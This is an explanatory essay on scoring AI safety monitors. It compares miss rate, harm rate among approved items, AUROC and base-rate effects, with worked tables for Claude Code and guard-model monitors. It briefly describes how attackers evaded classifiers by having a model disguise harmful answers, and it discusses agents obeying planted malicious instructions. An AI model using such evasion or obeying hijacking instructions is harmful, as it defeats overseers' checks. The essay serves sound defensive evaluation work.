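# Judging AI safety monitors by the harm rate among what they approve

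## What a monitor does and the ways to score it

A safety monitor is a model, a rule or a person that checks what an AI system receives, writes or does, and approves, flags or blocks each item. Developers add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls that training brittle and treats the monitor as a second layer of defence.

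Monitors let some harmful items through and stop some harmless ones. To compare two monitors, or to decide whether one is good enough to deploy, people have to turn these errors into a score. Researchers and companies use several scores, which can rank the same monitors differently. One possible score is the share of approved items that are harmful.

### What monitors check and how they reach a verdict

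Some monitors read only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes one at Google DeepMind that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. Others read the model's answer as well. Anthropic's earlier monitors examined the prompt and answer separately, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could evade them by telling the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings. Anthropic's newer monitor reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

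For AI agents, which run commands and use tools on a user's behalf, the item a monitor judges is often a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that judges shell commands, web requests and similar actions before they run. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip this check, so the arithmetic below leaves them out.

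A monitor can take several forms. A text classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. An activation probe is much smaller and uses the internal numerical states that the monitored model already computes as it reads, so it takes very little compute to run. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as full Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Developers can also give a general language model written instructions and ask for its judgement. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of AI agents, does this with a small OpenAI model that is given each message or tool call separately, without any memory of earlier ones.

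People also serve as monitors, though not always well. Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands one at a time, and they approved 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

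Most automated monitors first produce a suspicion score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The judge in *ORBIT* returns a number between 0 and 1 and blocks at 0.5 or above by default. For most of their monitors, Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 and flagged an item if the average reached a chosen value. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the general case similarly, with a decision rule that maps a stream of safety signals to safe or unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more harmless items. Some monitors have no adjustable threshold, such as the prompted Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues tested, which answer yes or no.

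Responses to an alarm vary. *SafetyDrift* (2026) lists blocking the action, showing the agent a warning, pausing for human approval and suggesting a safer alternative. An approved item is one that goes through without any of these.

Companies often chain monitors together to save money or reduce false alarms. In Claude Code, a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders only the actions the first stage stopped. Because it can release those actions but can't stop new ones, it can reduce false alarms but can't reduce misses, and may add to them. Anthropic found that with both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. A score for such a system has to cover the whole chain, because the final verdict is what affects users.

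### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each item a monitor judges falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the item is harmful and whether the monitor stops it. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000,000 actions, 1,000 of them harmful, and a monitor stops 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged or blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
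| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one cell of this table, or a sum of cells, by another. The last column below gives the same rates for a "monitor" that approves everything.

| Rate | Calculation | This monitor | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful items ÷ all items reaching the monitor | 0.1% | 0.1% |
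| Recall | harmful items caught ÷ all harmful items | 90% | 0% |
| Miss rate | harmful items approved ÷ all harmful items | 10% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | harmless items flagged or blocked ÷ all harmless items | 1% | 0% |
| Approval rate | approved items ÷ all items | 98.91% | 100% |
| Harm rate among approved items | harmful approved items ÷ all approved items | 0.0101% | 0.1% |
| Precision at acceptance | harmless approved items ÷ all approved items | 99.9899% | 99.9% |
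| Residual ratio | harm rate among approved items ÷ base rate | 0.101 | 1 |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all items | 98.99% | 99.9% |

Statisticians call the harm rate among approved items the false omission rate. Researchers in selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, call the approval rate coverage. The residual ratio is the harm rate among approved items divided by the harm rate in the unfiltered traffic, and here it is about a tenth. A monitor that blocked one item in ten at random would stop about 100 harmful actions but still have a residual ratio of 1, because the items it approved would be, on average, as harmful as the unfiltered traffic.

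The bottom row of the table illustrates the standard objection to accuracy. The monitor removes nine-tenths of the harm but scores 98.99%, while approving everything scores 99.9%. Accuracy gives a missed harmful action and a false alarm the same weight, and when harm is this rare there are far more chances to raise a false alarm. The monitor makes 10,090 errors, nearly all of them false alarms, while approving everything results in only 1,000. To score higher on accuracy than approving everything, the monitor would have to raise fewer than 900 false alarms, the number of harmful actions it catches, which requires a false alarm rate below about 0.09%.

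Some alternatives have the same problem. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. In the example, only 900 of the 10,890 flagged items are harmful, so F1 is 0.15 despite the 90% recall. A variant called weighted F1 computes F1 separately for the harmful and harmless classes, then averages the two in proportion to class size. The monitor's weighted F1 is 0.994, while approving everything gets 0.9985, so weighted F1 wrongly ranks approving everything higher, as accuracy does.

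Another common score, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing monitors before anyone has chosen a threshold. But an operator has to run the monitor at a particular threshold, and a monitor that ranks items well overall can still perform poorly there. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was reading. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had set in advance to keep false alarms to at most 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The sample is small,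 just short of the 40 cases Gao had set as the minimum, so the result is weak evidence about the probe's true recall, but it shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm.

All these rates also depend on what counts as one item. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate on each check. If a harmless task involves ten checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. Two teams could therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same monitor if one counted checks and the other counted ten-check tasks.

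### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The miss rate and the harm rate among approved items sound alike. The miss rate is the chance that a harmful item gets approved, which is 10% in the example. The harm rate among approved items is the chance that an approved item is harmful, which is about 0.01%. The same 100 actions sit on top of both fractions. Dividing them by the 1,000 harmful actions gives the miss rate, and dividing them by the 989,110 approved actions gives the harm rate, so the two differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Bayes' theorem connects them:

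P(harmful | approved) = P(approved | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(approved) = 0.10 × 0.001 ÷ 0.98911 ≈ 0.000101

That formula includes the base rate, so the miss rate alone is not enough to calculate the harm rate among approved items.

Published work does not always distinguish the two. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial and open-source guardrails, which are monitors that filter a language model's outputs, and calls one of its main quantities "residual risk". A reader could easily take that to mean the risk left in what users see. The paper's formula is P(accepted | harmful), which is the miss rate, but its wording describes a third quantity, the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. That is the share of all items that are both harmful and approved. In the running example, it is 100 in 1,000,000,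 or 0.01%. Someone who took a residual risk of 10% in that example to mean that one in ten approved answers is harmful would overstate the harm rate by a factor of about 1,000.

In this example, the share of all items that are both harmful and approved is close to the harm rate among approved items only because the monitor approves nearly everything. Suppose its false alarm rate were 50% instead of 1%, with recall unchanged. The same 100 harmful actions would get through, still 0.01% of all actions. But the number of approved actions would fall to 499,600, so the harm rate among approved items would double to 0.02% without any additional harm.

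Earlier work on monitors for drones and self-driving cars was more careful about this. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) scored a monitor on the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and how much it disrupts the system's normal operation. For a simple image classifier, their "residual hazard" is the share of all inputs on which the classifier is wrong and the monitor does not activate. They also point to an older pair of measures from selective prediction, coverage and "selective risk". Selective risk is the hazard among only the inputs where the monitor does not activate, and the harm rate among approved items derives directly from it. Guerin and colleagues object that the pair does not account for the damage a wrong rejection can do.

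The labels in more recent papers need the same care:

- "Safety Rate" in *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI agents, is recall.
- "Bypass rate" in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) is the miss rate. The paper reports it next to the share of unsafe episodes in which the harm physically happens, which is usually lower, since an agent may fail at a harmful task that the monitor let through.
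- "Harm Rate" in *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, divides harmful runs by all runs, whether or not anything intervened.

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code monitor has a milder version of the problem. It describes recall on real dangerous actions as measuring "the risk that still remains" with the monitor running. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 such actions, which staff picked because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. This small sample can be used to estimate how often the monitor misses a dangerous action, but the share of approved actions that are dangerous also depends on how often Claude attempts one, which the sample doesn't measure. If one in every thousand actions reaching the monitor were dangerous, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would leave about 0.017% of the approved actions dangerous.

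### The question in dispute

People disagree about which of these numbers to use when choosing between monitors or judging whether a monitor is fit to use. There are five main answers.

- Accuracy: choose the monitor with the most correct verdicts. Pramod and colleagues note that papers on guard models still report accuracy or F1.
- Recall first: catch as much harm as possible and deal with the false alarms afterwards, as Anthropic does in the first stage of its Claude Code monitor.
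- Recall at a fixed false alarm rate: decide how many harmless items the operator can afford to stop, then catch as much harm as that budget allows. Pramod and colleagues score monitors this way, with a budget of 10%.
- Harm among approved items: judge the monitor by how much harm is left in what it lets through.
- Total expected cost: put a price on each kind of error and choose the monitor with the smallest bill.

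In the running example, the monitor prevents 900 misses but raises 9,990 false alarms, so by expected cost it is worth having if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which few people would accept when a miss means a deleted database and a false alarm means a moment's delay. Expected cost can also give more weight to severe harms, whereas every rate in the table counts trivial and catastrophic harms equally.

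It is hard to decide how much each kind of error should count. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their probe by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Ordinary traffic gets a heavy weight because attacks are rare, so the weights combine how bad each error is with how many chances there are to make it. Another company could justify quite different weights.

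The choice of score can reverse the verdict on a monitor. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that watch robots for signs of failure and can interrupt them. Scores based on detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when the score was the overall result of acting on the alarms, the monitors did better than never intervening in none of 15 comparisons, and better than random alarms at the same frequency in only 5. The robots in those 15 comparisons were running a strong control policy. With deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often, one of the monitors did better than never intervening in three of six tests, and its advantage was largest where 34% of runs failed.

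## How the frequency of harm changes the score

In the running example, the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and about 0.01% of the actions it approves are harmful. That harm rate depends on 0.1% of incoming actions being harmful. If harmful actions were much more or less common, the harm rate would be very different, even with the same recall and false alarm rate.

### From three rates to one

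Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. A randomly chosen item is harmful and approved with probability b × m, and harmless and approved with probability (1 − b) × (1 − f). Together these two groups make up all the approved items, so Bayes' rule gives the harm rate among them, *h*:

h = b × m ÷ [b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f)]

When harm is rare, b × m is tiny and 1 − b is close to 1, which leaves a much simpler approximation:

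h ≈ b × m ÷ (1 − f)

Halving either the base rate or the miss rate halves the harm rate among approved items. The false alarm rate has much less influence. Raising it from 1% to 10% increases the harm rate by only a tenth, although the monitor then stops ten times as many harmless items.

The residual ratio, h ÷ b, is the miss rate divided by the approval rate. For rare harm it comes to about m ÷ (1 − f), which is 0.10 ÷ 0.99 = 0.101 in the example. Here is the same monitor on four kinds of traffic:

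| Base rate | Harm rate among approved items | Residual ratio | Share of flagged items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2% | 0.183 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.102 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.101 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990,000 | 0.101 | 0.09% |

The monitor's recall and false alarm rate are the same in every row, but the harm rate among approved items falls by a factor of about 90,000 from top to bottom. Over the same range, the flagged items go from almost all harmful to almost all harmless. In the bottom row, a reviewer would go through about 1,100 flags to find one harmful action.

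### The base-rate fallacy and its reverse

Security researchers have mostly worried about the last column. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

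Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be real, so recall makes little difference here. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring them. Several detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates that were ten to a thousand times too high for this network.

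The same article gives a formula for precision at acceptance, the chance that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm. Axelsson saw "no cause for concern" in this figure because it is close to 1 whatever the detector's recall, and called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". On the imagined network, precision at acceptance would be about 99.998% for a detector that caught only 10% of intrusions and 99.9998% for one that caught 90%.

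This is a good reason not to report precision at acceptance, but a weaker reason to ignore the harm rate. The same two results, written as harm rates, are 18 and 2 per million, a ninefold difference. The worse detector would let through 1.8 intrusions a day and the better one 0.2. Whether 1.8 a day is concerning depends on how much damage an intrusion does.

### Credit for traffic that was already safe

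The main objection to the harm rate among approved actions is that it depends on how safe the traffic is as well as how good the monitor is. Suppose one company runs the example's monitor on traffic where 0.1% of actions are harmful. Another runs a monitor with the same 1% false alarm rate but only 50% recall, on traffic where 0.01% of actions are harmful.

| | Harm among approved, 0.1% base rate | Harm among approved, 0.01% base rate |
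|---|---|---|
| 90% recall | 0.0101% | 0.0010% |
| 50% recall | 0.0505% | 0.0051% |
| No monitor | 0.1000% | 0.0100% |

On the same traffic, the second company's monitor would let through five times as much harm as the first's, yet the second company reports about half the harm rate, 0.0051% compared with 0.0101%. Even with its monitor switched off, the second company would report a very slightly lower rate than the first.

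A company could also lower its harm rate by sending more harmless items through the monitor. For example, if Anthropic made its Claude Code monitor check harmless file reads too, and the monitor approved them all, the harm rate among approved actions would fall even though the monitor caught no more harmful actions.

The objection matters less when people compare monitors on the same traffic. Bayes' rule has a neater form if rates are turned into odds, the number of harmful items for each harmless one:

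h ÷ (1 − h) = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [m ÷ (1 − f)]

The first bracket depends only on the traffic, and the second only on the monitor, as long as the monitor's error rates stay the same. Two monitors on the same traffic share the first bracket, so the one with the smaller m ÷ (1 − f) leaves the lower harm rate whether harm is common or rare. The base rate can distort only comparisons between different companies, products or periods.

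Someone deciding whether a product is safe enough to release may also want to consider how rarely the underlying model attempts anything harmful, since users benefit from that just as much as from a monitor stopping the attempts. But it is a mistake to credit the monitor with both.

### Scores that leave the base rate out

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI favour a score that the base rate does not affect. They studied how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour, including from its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Their score is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of harmless items that the monitor approves. For the running example, it is √(0.90 × 0.99), or 0.944, in every row of the first table.

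A blog post, *CoT monitorability*, uses a thought experiment to explain why it chose the geometric mean of recall and specificity over F1. Five models misbehave at rates from 90% down to 1%, and the monitor has 99% recall and 99% specificity on all of them. The models are equally easy to monitor, so a measure of monitorability should give them equal scores, as the geometric mean does. F1 makes the model that misbehaves least look the hardest to monitor, giving it 0.66 compared with 0.99 for the model that misbehaves most. (The post prints 0.33 instead of 0.66, but its own formula gives 0.66.)

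The harm rate among approved items is misleading in the opposite direction. It is 8.3% for the model that misbehaves most and 0.01% for the model that misbehaves least, even though the monitor is equally good at catching misbehavior in both. Leaving out the base rate of misbehavior makes sense for the question OpenAI's researchers were asking.

The geometric mean makes less sense for an operator choosing a monitor. The post points out that 64% recall with perfect specificity gives the same geometric mean as 80% recall with 80% specificity. On the example's million actions, the first monitor would miss 360 harmful actions and raise no false alarms, while the second would miss 200 and stop 199,800 harmless actions. Few operators would consider these monitors equally good.

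Other researchers put recall first. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ranked 14 guard models by recall on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. They also published each model's precision among flagged items, from which the other rates follow. Four of the 14 show what happens:

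| Guard model | Rank by recall | Recall | False alarm rate | Harm rate among approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1 | 84.0% | 46.0% | 26.4% |
| PoliteGuard | 9 | 58.7% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 45.5% | 11.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 13 | 24.9% | 7.2% | 49.4% |

Qwen Guard has the highest recall and the lowest harm rate among the texts it approves. PoliteGuard has higher recall than ShieldGemma and GPT-OSS Safeguard, but also a higher harm rate than either. It flags harmless texts almost as often as harmful ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a text is harmless.

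Qwen Guard's first place also depends on a decision about labels. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. This raised recall from 47% to 84% and the false alarm rate from about 7% to 46%. On the running example's traffic, the change would catch about 370 more harmful actions and stop about 390,000 more harmless ones. Those false alarm rates may not hold in a real product, since every safe text in the benchmark came from a single dataset of web text. But a ranking by recall doesn't include false alarms, so it would favor the change however many harmless actions were stopped.

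A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested content moderators on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta, caught 92% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B, from Alibaba, caught 91% and flagged 19%. Llama has slightly higher recall, but on traffic where harm is rare, its residual ratio would be about 0.51 and Qwen's about 0.11. Llama's ratio is higher because it approves so few harmless items that the harm it misses makes up a larger share of what it approves.

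Hu also compared the models by expected cost, which includes the burden of false alarms that the harm rate among approved items leaves out. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected cost of the models. It misses 54% of harmful items but flags only 10% of harmless ones. At that base rate, 0.60% of the items OLMo approves are harmful, compared with 0.10% for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Gemma gets its lower figure partly by flagging 27% of harmless items. Under Hu's formula, running no monitor would have a lower expected cost than using either model, and OLMo becomes better than no monitor only when a miss is weighted about 21 times as heavily as a false alarm.

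### Dividing out the base rate, or fixing it

Reporting the residual ratio next to the harm rate is the simplest way to answer the objection about safe traffic. In the two-company comparison, the ratio is 0.101 for the monitor with 90% recall and 0.505 for the one with 50%, which is the right order because a lower ratio is better. The ratio shifts when harm is common, as in the 50% row of the first table. Reporting m ÷ (1 − f), which medical statisticians call the negative likelihood ratio, avoids this problem.

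The ratio of the harm rate to the base rate cannot replace the harm rate itself, because removing nine-tenths of the harm leaves much more harm in traffic that is 10% harmful than in traffic that is 0.001% harmful. Dividing by the base rate also doesn't remove every effect of the traffic, because the miss rate and false alarm rate depend on which harmful and harmless items arrive.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this for harmless items. They tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 77% of attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That figure would rise to 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and fall to 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives",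 the kind that detectors most easily mistake for attacks.

The harm rate among approved sessions changes less than the share of alarms that are real, by a factor of about 1.4 rather than three. With the same error rates, it is 0.53% when the harmless sessions are all ordinary and 0.76% when they are all hard. The harm rate changes less because it depends on the false alarm rate, f, only through 1 − f, the share of harmless sessions that the monitor approves.

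Harmless traffic can have a larger effect when an operator uses it to set the threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from a second collection, LMSYS-Chat. Keeping false alarms at 1% on LMSYS-Chat required stricter thresholds for flagging, which let more harm through. In one set of 344 requests, a guard model called WildGuard let through 258 instead of 177.

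Another option is to calculate every score as if the base rate were an agreed reference value. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) does this for precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, with fraud detection as one of its examples. The method reweights false alarms to the number expected at the reference rate. In a simulation that lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, ordinary precision-based scores changed greatly, even with the best possible model for the data each time, while the reweighted scores barely changed. Applying the method to approved items only requires replacing b with the reference value in the formula for h.

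Siblini and colleagues warn against choosing an arbitrary reference. On four datasets where under 1% of items were positive, scores calculated at a 50% reference ranked models more as AUROC did than as the original precision-based scores did. The harm rate at a fixed threshold avoids this problem, since the odds formula gives the same ranking at any reference. But a 50% reference would make the rate itself badly misleading. It would be 9.2% in the running example, where users face about 0.01%.

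A reference value also fixes only the amount of harm, not the mix of kinds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) addresses this for chatbots by multiplying the failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in WildChat. A 1% failure rate in a rare category produces far fewer harmful answers than the same rate in a common one. The harm rate among approved items is especially sensitive to the mix because it is nearly proportional to the miss rate, which can vary a lot from one kind of harm to another.

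### An audit of a child-safety service

In an audit from October 2026, Tuzhykov (*SITO*) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms with young users can call to screen messages. The test covered six categories: payment fraud, recruitment of people to move stolen money, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. Language models wrote all 2,332 cases, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. There were 1,179 harmful cases and 1,153 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, closely resembled harmful ones. A message counted as flagged if the service recommended some action on it.

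On English text, the service caught between 84.9% and 94.1% of harmful cases, depending on the category, and flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless ones. Pooled, recall was 88.6% and the false alarm rate 1.3%. Tuzhykov did not report a harm rate among approved messages, but it follows from the pooled figures:

| Assumed base rate | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | Harm rate among approved messages |
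|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 78% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 88% | 1.3% |

When harm is rare, the residual ratio is about 0.12, close to the ratio in the running example. On the English test set, where half the cases are harmful, about 10% of approved messages would be harmful. A platform that quoted that 10% for its ordinary traffic would greatly exaggerate the danger.

The pooled figures also combine groups of writers whose messages the service caught at very different rates. Across all languages, it caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties about ongoing harm. With a 1% base rate and the audit's overall false alarm rate, the harm rate among approved messages would be about 0.05% if perpetrators wrote all the harmful messages and about 0.37%, or seven times as high, if third parties did. The two kinds of miss may not deserve the same weight,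 because approving a third party's report means losing a warning, while approving a perpetrator's message means letting through an attack on a child. The service might also have done better on the third-party reports if Tuzhykov had used the settings it offers for them.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the headline figures. Two families of language models wrote nearly all the test cases. On a small set from a third family, the service caught 19 of 28 harmful cases (68%) and flagged 2 of 26 harmless ones. Those rates would triple the residual ratio, but the estimate is rough because there were so few cases. Tuteliq had engaged the consultancy ImproveIT Solutions to arrange a study, and the consultancy paid for it. Tuteliq provided free access to its service and checked the manuscript for factual errors, but had no editorial control.

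Tuzhykov reported the share of correct flags at several assumed base rates because no test set could supply the real one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) likewise recommends reporting results for impersonation defences over a plausible range of base rates, since the exact rate is rarely known, and separately for types of request whose rates differ. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but the range can be very wide. When harm is rare, a tenfold uncertainty about the base rate becomes a tenfold uncertainty about the harm rate among approved items. In staged tests of AI agents, the experimenters set the base rate themselves. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

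### Why a factory's worst-case limit does not carry over

If nobody knows the base rate, it would be useful to have a limit that holds for all of them. Manufacturers have one for a closely related measure. In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes a few items from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the whole lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Staff then commonly inspect every item in the rejected lots and replace the defective ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out the calculation in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* The average outgoing quality is the long-run share of defects in everything that leaves the inspection:

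average outgoing quality = P(lot accepted) × p × (N − n) ÷ N

Here p is the share of incoming items that are defective, N is the lot size and n is the sample size. In an example from *What is an average outgoing quality (AOQ) curve?* by the statistics software company Minitab, an inspector samples 52 pens from a shipment of 5,000. If 1.5% of incoming pens are defective, 1.42% of outgoing pens are.

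A rule that accepts the shipment when the sample contains at most two bad pens reproduces this figure. Outgoing defects rise to a maximum of about 2.6% when about 4.3% of incoming pens are defective, then fall to about 1% when 10% are defective and 0.02% when 20% are. They fall because very bad shipments nearly always fail the sample check, and staff then inspect every pen and replace the bad ones. The maximum is called the average outgoing quality limit. A factory can promise that its outgoing defects will average no more than this limit without knowing how good its incoming shipments are.

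A monitor that judges actions one by one has no such limit, because it does not inspect more thoroughly when more of the incoming actions are harmful. The monitor in the running example misses 10% of harmful actions whether they are rare or common, so the harm rate among approved actions keeps rising with the base rate. It is 9.2% when half of incoming actions are harmful, 48% when 90% are, 91% when 99% are, and 100% when all are.

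The factory also replaces bad items with good ones, which count in the outgoing total, whereas blocked actions drop out of the approved total. If an operator replaced every blocked action with a harmless one and counted the replacements, the harmful share of the outgoing total would be b × m, which could never exceed the 10% miss rate. That limit is loose, and it applies to a different measure from the harm rate among approved actions.

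An operator could get closer to the factory's procedure by sampling actions from each session and checking the entire session whenever the sample looked bad. But the factory's limit holds only if full inspection finds every defect. The standards body ASTM describes rejected lots as "completely cleared of defectives". That may be realistic for pens, but an operator whose full check missed some harmful actions would again let more through as the base rate rose.

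## Setting the threshold and guaranteeing the harm rate

A monitor has no built-in ceiling like the factory's, so an operator who wants to keep the harm rate among approved items below some figure has to choose a threshold that achieves this and then gather evidence that it works.

A harm rate means little without the approval rate, because an operator can achieve a low harm rate by setting a threshold that approves almost nothing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, and the operator sets the threshold so strictly that the monitor approves only the ten items with the lowest suspicion scores. If all ten are harmless, the harm rate is zero, but the approval rate is 0.1% and the monitor has blocked 9,890 harmless items.

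### The curve of harm rate against approval rate

The same trade-off arises for any system that may decline to answer. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for declining and a general relation between how often a system errs and how often it declines. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off, where coverage is the share of inputs the system answers and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

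*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured the trade-off on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When the network had to classify every image, it was wrong about 6.5% of the time. Letting it decline the 4% of images it was least confident about cut the error rate on the rest to 4.9%, and letting it decline 21% cut the rate to 0.9%.

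The curve for a monitor uses "approves" in place of "answers" and "harmful" in place of "wrong". Each threshold gives one point, with an approval rate and a harm rate among the approved items. When the monitor approves everything, the harm rate equals the base rate. A monitor that scores items at random stays at the base rate however many it blocks. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a perfect monitor reaches a harm rate of zero at a 99% approval rate.

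*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. An operator can set a maximum harm rate and approve as many items as it allows, or set a minimum approval rate and minimize the harm rate among the approved items. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* contrasts both with an approach that requires assigning a penalty to each error.

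Published curves may count different errors as "risk", so the definition is worth checking. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studied guardrails whose operators may not read customers' prompts. It used separate models to estimate whether each guardrail verdict was correct, so that an operator could set the doubtful ones aside. On 13 public datasets, the three guardrails tested were right 58% to 69% of the time on average. With the best settings, an operator could keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of verdicts at an error rate of 15%. Those errors include wrongful blocks as well as missed harm, so the 15% is not a harm rate among approved items.

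### Two monitors and the price of an error

Suppose an operator is choosing between two monitors for the same 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Monitor A approves 9,000 items, 20 of them harmful. Monitor B approves 9,900, 50 of them harmful.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items approved | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless items blocked | 920 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 99% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
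| Accuracy | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Harm rate among approved items | 0.22% | 0.51% |

B is more accurate, but A has the lower harm rate. Either can have the lower expected loss, depending on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with B, A stops 30 more harmful items and blocks 870 more harmless ones, which is 29 wrongful blocks for each extra harmful item stopped. A therefore has the lower expected loss only if letting one harmful item through is worse than 29 wrongful blocks.

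Adding the options of approving everything and blocking everything gives the full range:

| Cost of one passed harm, in wrongful blocks | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Approve everything |
| 1 to 29 | Monitor B |
| 29 to 449 | Monitor A |
| More than 449 | Block everything |

Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to set a target for risk because it is often hard to put realistic numbers on how bad each outcome is. In their example of a self-driving car's autopilot, someone would have to do this for both a wrong decision and handing control back to the driver. But a target still implies how bad one outcome is relative to another. An operator who insists on a harm rate below 0.3% has to choose A over B, which makes sense only if a passed harm is at least 29 times as bad as a wrongful block.

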